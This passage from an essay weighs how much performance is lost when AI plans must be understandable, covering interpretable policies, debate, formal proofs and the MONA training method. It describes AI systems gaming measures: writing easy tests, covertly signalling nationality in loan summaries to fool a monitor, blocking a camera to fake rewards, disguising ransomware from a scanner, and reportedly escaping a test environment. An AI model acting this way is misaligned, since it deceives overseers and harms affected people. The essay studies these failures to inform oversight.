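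Reinforcement learning allows a more direct comparison because researchers can run a readable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a neural one on the same task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks that already performed well. Some were decision trees or simple weighted sums, and others were networks much smaller than the originals. The small policies almost always matched the originals on classic control problems, such as getting an underpowered car up a hill, but on average they performed worse on simulated robots and Atari video games.

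That average is a poor estimate of how much performance is lost by requiring policies that people can understand. It covers small policies of every kind, not just the best one for each task. The small policies were also trained to imitate opaque ones, and simplifying a policy after the fact tends to exaggerate the loss. But the Atari policies received a list of the objects on the screen, which removed the hardest part of the problem. The best kind of small policy varied by task, with decision trees tending to do best on Atari and small networks on the control problems. Kohler and colleagues measured interpretability by a program's size and the time it took to choose an action, and did not test whether people understood it.

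In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched directly for readable policies by having a language model write short Python programs and revise them using images of how each one behaved. One task was to land a simulated spacecraft, and the other was to drive a racing car using only the picture on the screen. After 2,000 requests to a fairly small language model, the programs performed about as well as neural policies trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method. Both methods had 10,000 practice runs for the spacecraft and 8,000 for the car. The neural policies might have improved with more practice, and they started without the general knowledge that a language model brings. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compared three other ways of evolving programs on the same spacecraft task and also found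 them competitive with neural policies.

A readable policy can still be hard to follow. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a factory rule that adds up five weighted measurements and a constant. If the total is above zero, the factory gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. The weights show that this happens when many operations are available and take similar amounts of time. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations, but nobody has yet tested the factory rules on people. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) presents a way to measure how much simplifying a particular tree reduces its reward. The method removes branches step by step and records the reward after each cut, so an owner can stop when the next cut would lose too much.

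### Long plans and opponents

Most of these results come from noisy predictions or from problems that turned out to have short solutions. A long plan against an opponent may offer neither advantage. Chess has no randomness, so noise is no reason to expect a large Rashomon set. Small errors also add up over many steps. A policy that finds a sound move 99% of the time gets through a 60-move game without a mistake only about 55% of the time. An opponent can also look for situations where a simple rule fails and create them.

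A readable rule can make this worse if the opponent gets to read it. Rudin answers a similar worry about scoring systems by arguing that people can game only badly designed ones. With a well-designed credit score, for instance, someone who raises their score should have become a safer borrower. That answer works when the owner is happy for others to meet the standard, but a company bidding at an auction gains nothing by letting its rivals predict its bids. The company would have to understand its own strategy while keeping it secret from them. Opaque policies have weaknesses too, and their owners are less likely to find them by inspection.

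*PolicyEvolve* (2025) does test readable programs against opponents. A language model writes policies for multi-player games, and a new policy joins the main pool only after it wins more than 60% of its games against policies already there. But the pool contains only programs produced by the same process, so these wins show that readable policies can improve through competition, not that they could keep up with an unrestricted neural opponent.

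The length of a plan matters less than it might seem, because a short rule can govern many decisions. Borg's one-line formula governs a vast number of them, and a short rule for responding to events could likewise guide a company for years. But such a rule is hard to find. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic way to score candidates, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. No simulator can reliably score a thirty-year plan to gain influence over rivals. An AI searching for opaque plans would face the same problem, so the lack of a simulator does not by itself mean that requiring understandable plans gives up more. It does make the successes in data centres and simulated spacecraft weak evidence about plans of that kind.

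Chance plays a large part in business and politics, so many plans should have nearly the same expected value, just as chance left the water company's models nearly equal in accuracy. But a small difference can matter when a decision is repeated. The company's checklist was only two percentage points less accurate than its complex model, yet with 10,000 pumps that means 200 more wrong predictions a year.

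## The view that owners need to check plans, not understand them

Google's engineers relied on tests rather than a full explanation when they adopted AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula. Christiano would similarly let owners rely on checks for plans they could not have devised and may never fully understand. On this view, a plan must be evaluable in Wei Dai's sense, with help from AI assistants, but owners need not understand it. The comprehension cost could then be small even if people could follow very few of the best plans.

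### Judging plans with AI assistants

Christiano describes one arrangement in his essay *Concrete approval-directed agents*. A learning system, A, proposes an action, and 99% of the time the action goes ahead. Otherwise a second system, B, may challenge it, and a human operator then scores both the proposal and the challenge. The operator can first consult any number of other AI assistants, which work by the same rules, except that they can always be challenged. A is rewarded for good proposals and B for appropriate challenges. Only reviewed proposals are scored, so training pushes A to choose every action as though someone were about to review it.

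Christiano says this rests on three hopes. *Explicability* means that an AI is nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them, which differs from how Kambhampati's group uses the word. *Efficacy* means that an operator with assistants can judge a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. *Soundness* means that the AI can't learn to win approval it doesn't deserve, for instance by manipulating the operator.

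Even a simple machine might be unable to explain its choices. Christiano points out that training a drone to fly well is much easier than building one that can tell a person why a particular motor movement was right. One of his main concerns is that requiring human understanding might significantly harm performance. Assisted evaluation therefore has its own comprehension requirement, which excludes plans whose merits the AI cannot explain in a form that an assisted person can judge.

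Software is a more encouraging example. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many subtle bugs in it, but if another model pointed out a possible bug, confirming it would be far easier than finding it.

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, questioned whether this could continue as planners improve. In a discussion with Christiano in December 2022, he imagined people and a supervising AI who can judge plans up to one day ahead. The planning AI learns to avoid bad plans of that length. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful long-term plan, which the supervisors approve because they can't judge plans that long.

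Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability without carrying out plans that took years. He suggested that it might have reasoned from shorter cases, or picked up habits of thought that helped on other tasks. He argued that, whatever the answer, the supervisor would benefit too. In the setup they were discussing, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one model and learn from the same data and experiments. The planner earns reward when assisted people expect its plans to turn out well, and the supervisor earns reward when assisted people judge its answers accurate. Alfour suggested that a planner might look up teaching techniques online and try ten before one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor could use the same technique to understand the planner's proposals.

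Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's own implicit beliefs, though he did not expect it to foresee everything. Sharing a model makes that level of accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee it. Training can always produce a supervisor that reports what the planner believes, and Christiano expected a different result only if something else scored better. A persuasive false answer may score better if people can't tell it from a true one. He said his research focused on cases where the planner knows something that the supervisor fails to use.

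### How a weak checker can verify a strong prover

Suppose a woman tells a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical pens are different colours. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows her the pens and asks whether he swapped them. She will always be right if the colours differ, but can only guess if they don't, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row by guessing is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he can be almost certain that the pens differ, though he still can't see any difference.

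Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an *interactive proof*. A powerful *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* of modest ability, which asks questions that a liar cannot keep answering correctly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) starts from two theorems about such proofs. The first is that a verifier working in *polynomial time* (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponentially long. The second, the PCP theorem, applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check. A prover can encode a solution to such a problem so that the verifier learns something useful about whether it is correct from only three randomly chosen bits.

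Both theorems need a task with an exact definition, such as the code of a program that tests whether a solution is right. Human judgement has no such definition. An AI that drafts a contract can ask people whether a clause is fair, but nobody can write down the calculation that produces their answers. Computer scientists call such a source of answers a *black box*, and both theorems are false when a computation may consult one.

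### Debate between AIs

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Suppose one AI says that a million-step calculation ends in "yes", and the other disagrees. The first AI states what the calculation looks like halfway through. If its answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error, so its opponent picks that half and they repeat the process. After about twenty rounds, a single step is left, and the judge checks it. An honest AI passes this check whichever halves its opponent picks, because every step is right.

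The original theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, so it might have been able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption. In their simplest protocol, one AI writes out all the steps of its argument, the other names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time that grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

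People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result in which human answers vary. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, it estimates what share of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If its opponent disputes an estimate of three-quarters, the judge asks a sample of people, and the AI wins if the true share is close enough to three-quarters.

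The size of that sample is proportional to *K*², where an error of one percentage point in the predicted human answers can shift the probability of the final result by at most *K* percentage points. *K* is low if the result is an average opinion, and very high if the result is whether an odd or even number of people would say yes, since a single changed answer reverses it. Even with *K* equal to 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers on the disputed step. The smallest workable number may be lower, since proofs like this are rarely designed to find it, but a sample size that stays fixed as arguments get longer can still be impractically large.

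The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately, and training has to find the honest winning strategy. People's judgements must be sound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. Most importantly for an owner, the theorems cover only arguments that people could check step by step, given enough time. Debate therefore helps with an accelerator design whose justification is too long for anyone to read, but only if physicists can judge each step.

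Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have not solved the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. If debaters can use arguments of unlimited length, a dishonest one can quickly construct an argument with a flaw that its honest opponent would need exponential time to find. The opponent might be sure that the conclusion is false but still be unable to tell the judge which step to check.

### Mathematics accepted before people understand it

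Mathematics has exact definitions, so checking can go furthest there. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets people write theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the company Axiom Math has reversed the usual order of work. Its AI writes a proof in Lean, a separate program checks it, and mathematicians then add an explanation.

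In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. People could not carefully read hundreds of research papers nearly that fast. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led OpenAI to withdraw three of the papers without Lean code.

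When a proof passes the check, people can concentrate on whether the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Buzzard gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of how easily they can get this wrong. The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the attempt is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would at least reject any proof of that false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

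The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needs much less trust. The conjecture concerns functions that turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others by polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant, calculated from the function's rates of change, tells mathematicians whether they can reverse the function near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function reverses the whole thing. In July 2026 mathematicians using the AI system Claude Fable found a function of three variables that breaks the rule:

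*F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient student could confirm this by hand without learning why the formula works or how anyone thought of it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, verifies the counterexample in another proof assistant, Isabelle.

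The mathematician Terence Tao called the verification extremely quick in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), but wrote that the construction looked like a "massive miracle". More than a thousand terms in the determinant could have been nonzero, but all of them vanish. One day after the announcement, he published an explanation that removes most of the mystery. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. This is why the counterexample sends three points to the same point. But if the two polynomials have no root in common, each factor can still be identified after a small change to the cubic, so the multiplication is locally reversible.

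To finish, Tao needed to show that some three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He proved this by calculation, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but leaves its coefficients as an open problem.

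Someone who refused to accept the counterexample until they understood it would have lost little, because a good explanation appeared within a day. But the problem was famous, the answer was short, and one of the world's best-known mathematicians took an interest. Explanations for hundreds of less famous results may take much longer. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand major results produced by AI.

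### Tested reliability in medicine

Unlike a proof, a plan has effects when someone carries it out, and its value depends on them. When no proof is available, an owner can look at how well similar plans have worked. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors already do this. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. An engineer can explain why a bridge stands because the relevant physics is largely known, but much of the biology behind medicine is still unknown.

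London also gives cases where trusting an explanation led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died. London concludes that careful testing should count for more than a plausible mechanism. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will make up for the lost accuracy.

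Christiano similarly allows that people don't need an explanation if they can let an AI do a task and see how well it went. Banks apply the same idea when they compare a credit model's forecasts with what borrowers later do. But a drug trial works because many patients have the same illness, the results arrive within a few years, and the trial can stop if the drug proves harmful. An owner who wants a single accelerator, or a plan for gaining influence over thirty years, has no such series of cases to learn from.

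Even a thorough test can measure the wrong thing. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. In the hospital records they did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home could have killed the people who most needed treatment. More tests against the same records would have confirmed the network's accuracy. Caruana's group chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A trial of the network in use might also have revealed the problem, but only by harming patients.

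### Whether checking is easier than devising

Yudkowsky worries about an AI that, unlike the pneumonia network, intends harm and hides it among effects nobody examined. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that checks fail routinely even without a hostile planner. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he researched almost any object in his house deeply, he would find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice them when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to remove them. He expects AI systems to do alignment research that is flawed in the same way, because the people who order it won't know what to look for.

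One commenter replied that Christiano's argument requires only that judging something is usually easier than making something equally complex, even if judging is still hard. By this reasoning, a refrigerator's unnoticed flaws would be evidence against the claim only if the buyer could more easily have built a better one. Other commenters pointed out that civilisation depends on people benefiting from work they could not do themselves, and that learning more about popular products often reveals good ideas as well as faults.

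The fact that checking a plan is easier than devising one matters less when the planner is an AI that can search much harder than any manufacturer. Suppose a check wrongly passes one in every hundred bad accelerator designs, more or less at random. An AI that tries ten bad designs has about a 10% chance of finding one that passes, and an AI that tries a thousand is almost certain to find one. The check is still far easier than designing an accelerator, but it protects the owner much less.

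Checking a plan can also be harder than devising one. Another commenter observed that people writing their own programs can stick to methods they know, but a reviewer must deal with whatever is in the program. A good reviewer can send confusing code back and ask for something simpler. But an owner who rejects every plan that is hard to check may reject the best one.

Wentworth's deeper objection is that most real tasks have no formal specification. He can't write a program that tests whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that it was, he still couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. Buzzard's problem of reading a theorem's statement is a mild version of this, because mathematicians know what Fermat's Last Theorem should say, while an owner may not know exactly what they want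 from a plan.

Owners can still specify parts of what they want. They could require proof that an accelerator's control software will never let the magnets exceed a certain temperature, or that a trading program cannot spend more than its budget. Such proofs can prevent particular disasters without showing that the plan is good overall. Wentworth thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong that checking is generally easy, but he sees a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI.

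### The price of checking

Programmers spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct, several times the effort of writing it. AI is reducing the labour of such proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

Formal proofs can be enormous, however. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Theorem statements also get harder to read. Axiom Math has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about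 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the important ones. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Owners who rely on machine-checked plans would face a similar temptation to hurry, because rivals who skip the checks save money and time.

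## The view that the cost should be paid, and a training method that enforces it

Assisted checking works only for plans whose merits an AI can explain to a person. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect better planners to find many good plans that no amount of help will make clear. They compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Research on assisted evaluation tries to widen the spotlight. They would instead train the AI to stay inside it, even though they know it will miss some excellent strategies outside.

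This view starts from the difficulty of writing a reward that captures exactly what an owner wants. Suppose an AI earns a high reward with a strategy nobody can follow. It may have found a good strategy that people had never thought of, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation in which the reward no longer matches what the owner wants. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a winning strategy is good, and AlphaGo's Move 37 turned out to be brilliant. In most other work, people can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

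Whether it is worth restricting an AI to strategies people can understand depends on how good and how bad the other strategies are, and on how likely training is to find them. Suppose a company thinks unrestricted training has a 20% chance of finding an opaque strategy worth an extra $1 billion, and a 1% chance of finding one that would cost it $50 billion. By restricting the AI, the company gives up an expected gain of $200 million and avoids an expected loss of $500 million. The 1% is hard to estimate because it concerns strategies that nobody has seen or would recognise.

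### Reward hacking in several steps

An AI is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Developers mostly respond by patching, which means noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. Patching fails when they can't notice the behaviour.

A chatbot that flatters users to get better ratings hacks its reward in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps that work only together, as when a thief disables an alarm and then takes the money. It is usually harder to catch, because the early steps can look harmless and spoil the evidence people would use to judge the later ones. Farquhar and colleagues designed their training method, MONA, to address only multi-step reward hacking.

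### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes an AI in situation *s* towards the action *a* that maximises

*r(s, a) + E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]*

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. The number γ, which is at most 1, can make distant rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes.

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It replaces everything after the immediate reward with a judgement by the overseer:

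*r(s, a) + A(s, a)*

The approval A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the AI's prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without using the action's observed results.

Suppose an AI that runs a warehouse can either repair a conveyor belt or rearrange the shelves in an odd pattern. The repair earns 1 now and 5 later. The odd pattern earns nothing now and 10 later, but the overseer can't see any use for it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the totals are 6 and 10, so the AI learns to rearrange the shelves. Under MONA, the overseer foresees 5 from the repair and nothing from the pattern, so the totals are 6 and 0 and the AI learns to repair the belt. This happens whether the pattern would speed up deliveries or hide missing stock from the auditors. The owner loses 4 if the pattern would have sped up deliveries, but if it would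 have hidden missing stock, the reward of 10 would not have reflected a real benefit.

In ordinary training, a reward at the end of a task can strengthen the actions that led to it, including those taken many steps earlier, so an AI can learn a long plan that nobody foresaw. MONA prevents this by adjusting each action only according to that action's own reward and approval. The AI can still learn a plan with a hundred steps, but only if the overseer sees the value of each step. It may be able to work out a plan the overseer doesn't understand, but training gives it no incentive to carry that plan out. Farquhar and colleagues prove formally that, at any step, an agent under MONA can gain by influencing its current reward or approval, but not by influencing any later state or reward.

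The overseer only needs to see why an action should help once the AI proposes it, and doesn't have to predict the action or think of it unaided. MONA therefore enforces something close to Wei Dai's requirement that people understand the reasons for a plan, while still allowing the AI to plan better than its overseer. If the overseer uses a scoring procedure that nobody fully understands, MONA enforces only the looser requirement that plans can be evaluated.

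### A lower score and better programs

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that solved short Python problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. Another language model scored these tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program, and its second score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

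This setup rewards tests that are correct but too easy. If the task is to tell whether a number is prime, the model can write ten tests that use only even numbers above two. The right answer is "no" every time, so a program that always answers "no" passes all ten.

The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same scores. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write easy tests and poor programs that passed them. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Under MONA, it got a lower training score but wrote better programs. The model tried writing easy tests under both methods, but the reward for the program reinforced this habit only under ordinary reinforcement learning.

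The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it would happen in normal training. Gemini had already been trained a lot on coding problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly affected what it tried during training.

An owner who looked only at the training scores would have thought that MONA made the model worse. Let *p* be the plan an AI learns without the restriction and *q* the plan it learns with it. If M is the measured score and V the true value on the same scale, then

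*M(p) − M(q) = [ V(p) − V(q) ] + [ (M(p) − V(p)) − (M(q) − V(q)) ]*

The left-hand bracket is the real loss from the restriction, and the right-hand bracket is how much more the measure overrates the unrestricted plan than the restricted one. Suppose the unrestricted plan scores 0.95 but is worth 0.40, while the restricted plan scores 0.80 and is worth 0.65. The restriction makes the owner better off by 0.25, even though it lowers the score by 0.15, because the measure overrates the unrestricted plan by 0.55 and the restricted one by only 0.15.

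A real gain like this is consistent with the rule that comprehension cost can't be negative, because ordinary training did not find the best available plan. The unrestricted model was free to write thorough tests and a good program, but its rewards led it to do something else.

Part of an apparent comprehension cost can therefore be the loss of reward that the AI had gained by gaming the measure. This part is zero in chess and Go, where the score is exactly what the player wants, but it could be large for an AI rewarded for impressing customers. Farquhar and colleagues expect the plans with the highest reward to drift further from what people want as reinforcement learning gets better at finding them. If so, a widening gap in measured scores would not be enough to show that the comprehension cost was growing.

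Their second experiment, on loan applications, shows another way that a score can mislead. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

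With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalised it. The model had learned to covertly signal nationality through its tone, in one case describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, the model got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance. A bank would be wrong to treat the gap between the two scores as a cost of MONA, because the extra profit came from discrimination.

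### Better, worse and outcome-based approval

The third experiment uses a small grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25, their total rewards are 0.90 and 1.75.

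Farquhar and colleagues first gave the agent perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. Under MONA the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. They then let it consider more of its own future rewards before approval replaced them, and with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera.

They also added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the agent trained with MONA completed the task less consistently and needed a longer horizon to do well, meaning it had to consider more of its future rewards. Even with large errors, some horizon was long enough for the agent to do the task well and short enough to prevent the trick. Researchers can find that horizon on a grid by watching for a blocked camera. An owner who could not recognise tampering could not use this method to tell when the horizon had become too long.

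Heath (2026) returned to this experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The data that Farquhar and colleagues released include runs in which the agent was a neural network. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent ended up tampering 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never tampered and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath took these figures from the released data, so they confirm the original results but don't show that new runs would produce the same ones. Heath did reproduce the simpler version of the experiment, which uses no neural network.

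Real overseers are not perfect, so Heath also tried approval learned from examples. One model estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of tampering, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never tampered, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The fall from 99.9% to 11.9% is weak evidence of how much imperfect approval hurts performance. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the poor result mainly to too little training. The absence of tampering is not very reassuring either, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has had little chance to learn a more complicated trick. The approval also depended on a model trained to recognise tampering, while MONA is meant for owners who can't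 recognise it.

The method failed in a more revealing way when Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on results. In the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision after each rewritten application, and they used the outcome as the approval. The hidden messages came back. The model in training learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the fixed copy responded to it. Approval therefore has to reflect whether an action looks good to the overseer, rather than whether it worked.

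This rule gives up the kind of learning from results that Alex John London defends in medicine. If an AI trained with MONA had been the first to try aspirin, it would have received no reward for its patients' later recovery unless the overseer already had some reason to expect that recovery.

Owners can apply the rule more or less strictly. At the strictest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. That excludes any step that is useful only to a more skilled planner. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be if the AI carried on with the task. The overseer could also ask a prediction market or a research team. Plans then need to make sense only to those experts, but the owner has to trust them. For example, traders in a market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary,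 correctly predict a high reward, and never mention how the AI would get it. Less strictly still, the overseer can base approval on what happens in a simulation. If approval comes from the full results in the real world, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues expect measured reward to rise and safety to fall as approval depends more on results. They have not measured how quickly either changes in a realistic task.

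### What the restriction leaves open

MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. An AI that delivers a complete accelerator design in one answer has taken one very large step, so the owner depends entirely on the overseer's judgement of the whole design. A very capable AI might have to take very short steps, and nobody knows how much that would reduce its performance.

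The AI can also gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Letting it explain its actions may help the overseer see the value of unfamiliar ones, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to mislead. An AI may also plan ahead even if training never rewards planning. Language models, for example, learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. In 2020, AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection to short-sighted training, warning that a model might learn to pursue its own goals within a task. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that it won't happen.

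In January 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised developers not to train current systems with it. They argued that these systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking, so the possible loss of performance was not worth accepting. They recommended more monitoring first, but warned against using the monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

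In their example, an AI whose job is to make money using a computer discovers that it can send people ransomware, but a program that scans outgoing code catches the ransomware. If developers then train the AI not to set off the scanner, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that it goes undetected. Under MONA it would not learn this, because compressing the code would not look useful to the overseer, even one who had never thought of the trick. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. They would consider MONA even for current systems if an owner could not tolerate a low rate of disguised failures and did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

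### Limiting the AI instead of its plans

An owner who accepts a real loss of performance may fall behind rivals who don't. One answer is for everyone to accept a limit together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and pass each threshold only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argues shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost".

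Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions, so lower is better. With a perplexity of 8, the next piece of text is as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the *loss*, which developers track as they train a model to predict text.

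Human understanding is part of the reason for the proposal. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the proposal's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". But the limit applies to the model's capability. Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a person can monitor behaviour without understanding the reasons for it. The limit could therefore permit a model that acts on plans nobody understands, and rule out a more capable one even if people could follow all its plans.

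Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman saying that the limit could increase with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow". The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one did not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's version as a commitment not to cross a limit until a company's ability to "understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a particular milestone. Pachocki's version ties the limit to understanding more directly than Altman and Brockman do, but to understanding AI behaviour in general rather than each plan. Kaplan himself says he wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight,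 which also does not require people to understand its plans.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but wrote that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete scheme would need to mitigate. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Farquhar and colleagues worry about reinforcement learning in particular because, during it, an AI can learn long strategies that no one foresaw. A limit on loss alone would not restrict this stage, which is the training most likely to lead an AI to plans people can't understand.

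## Evidence from chess, Go and other games

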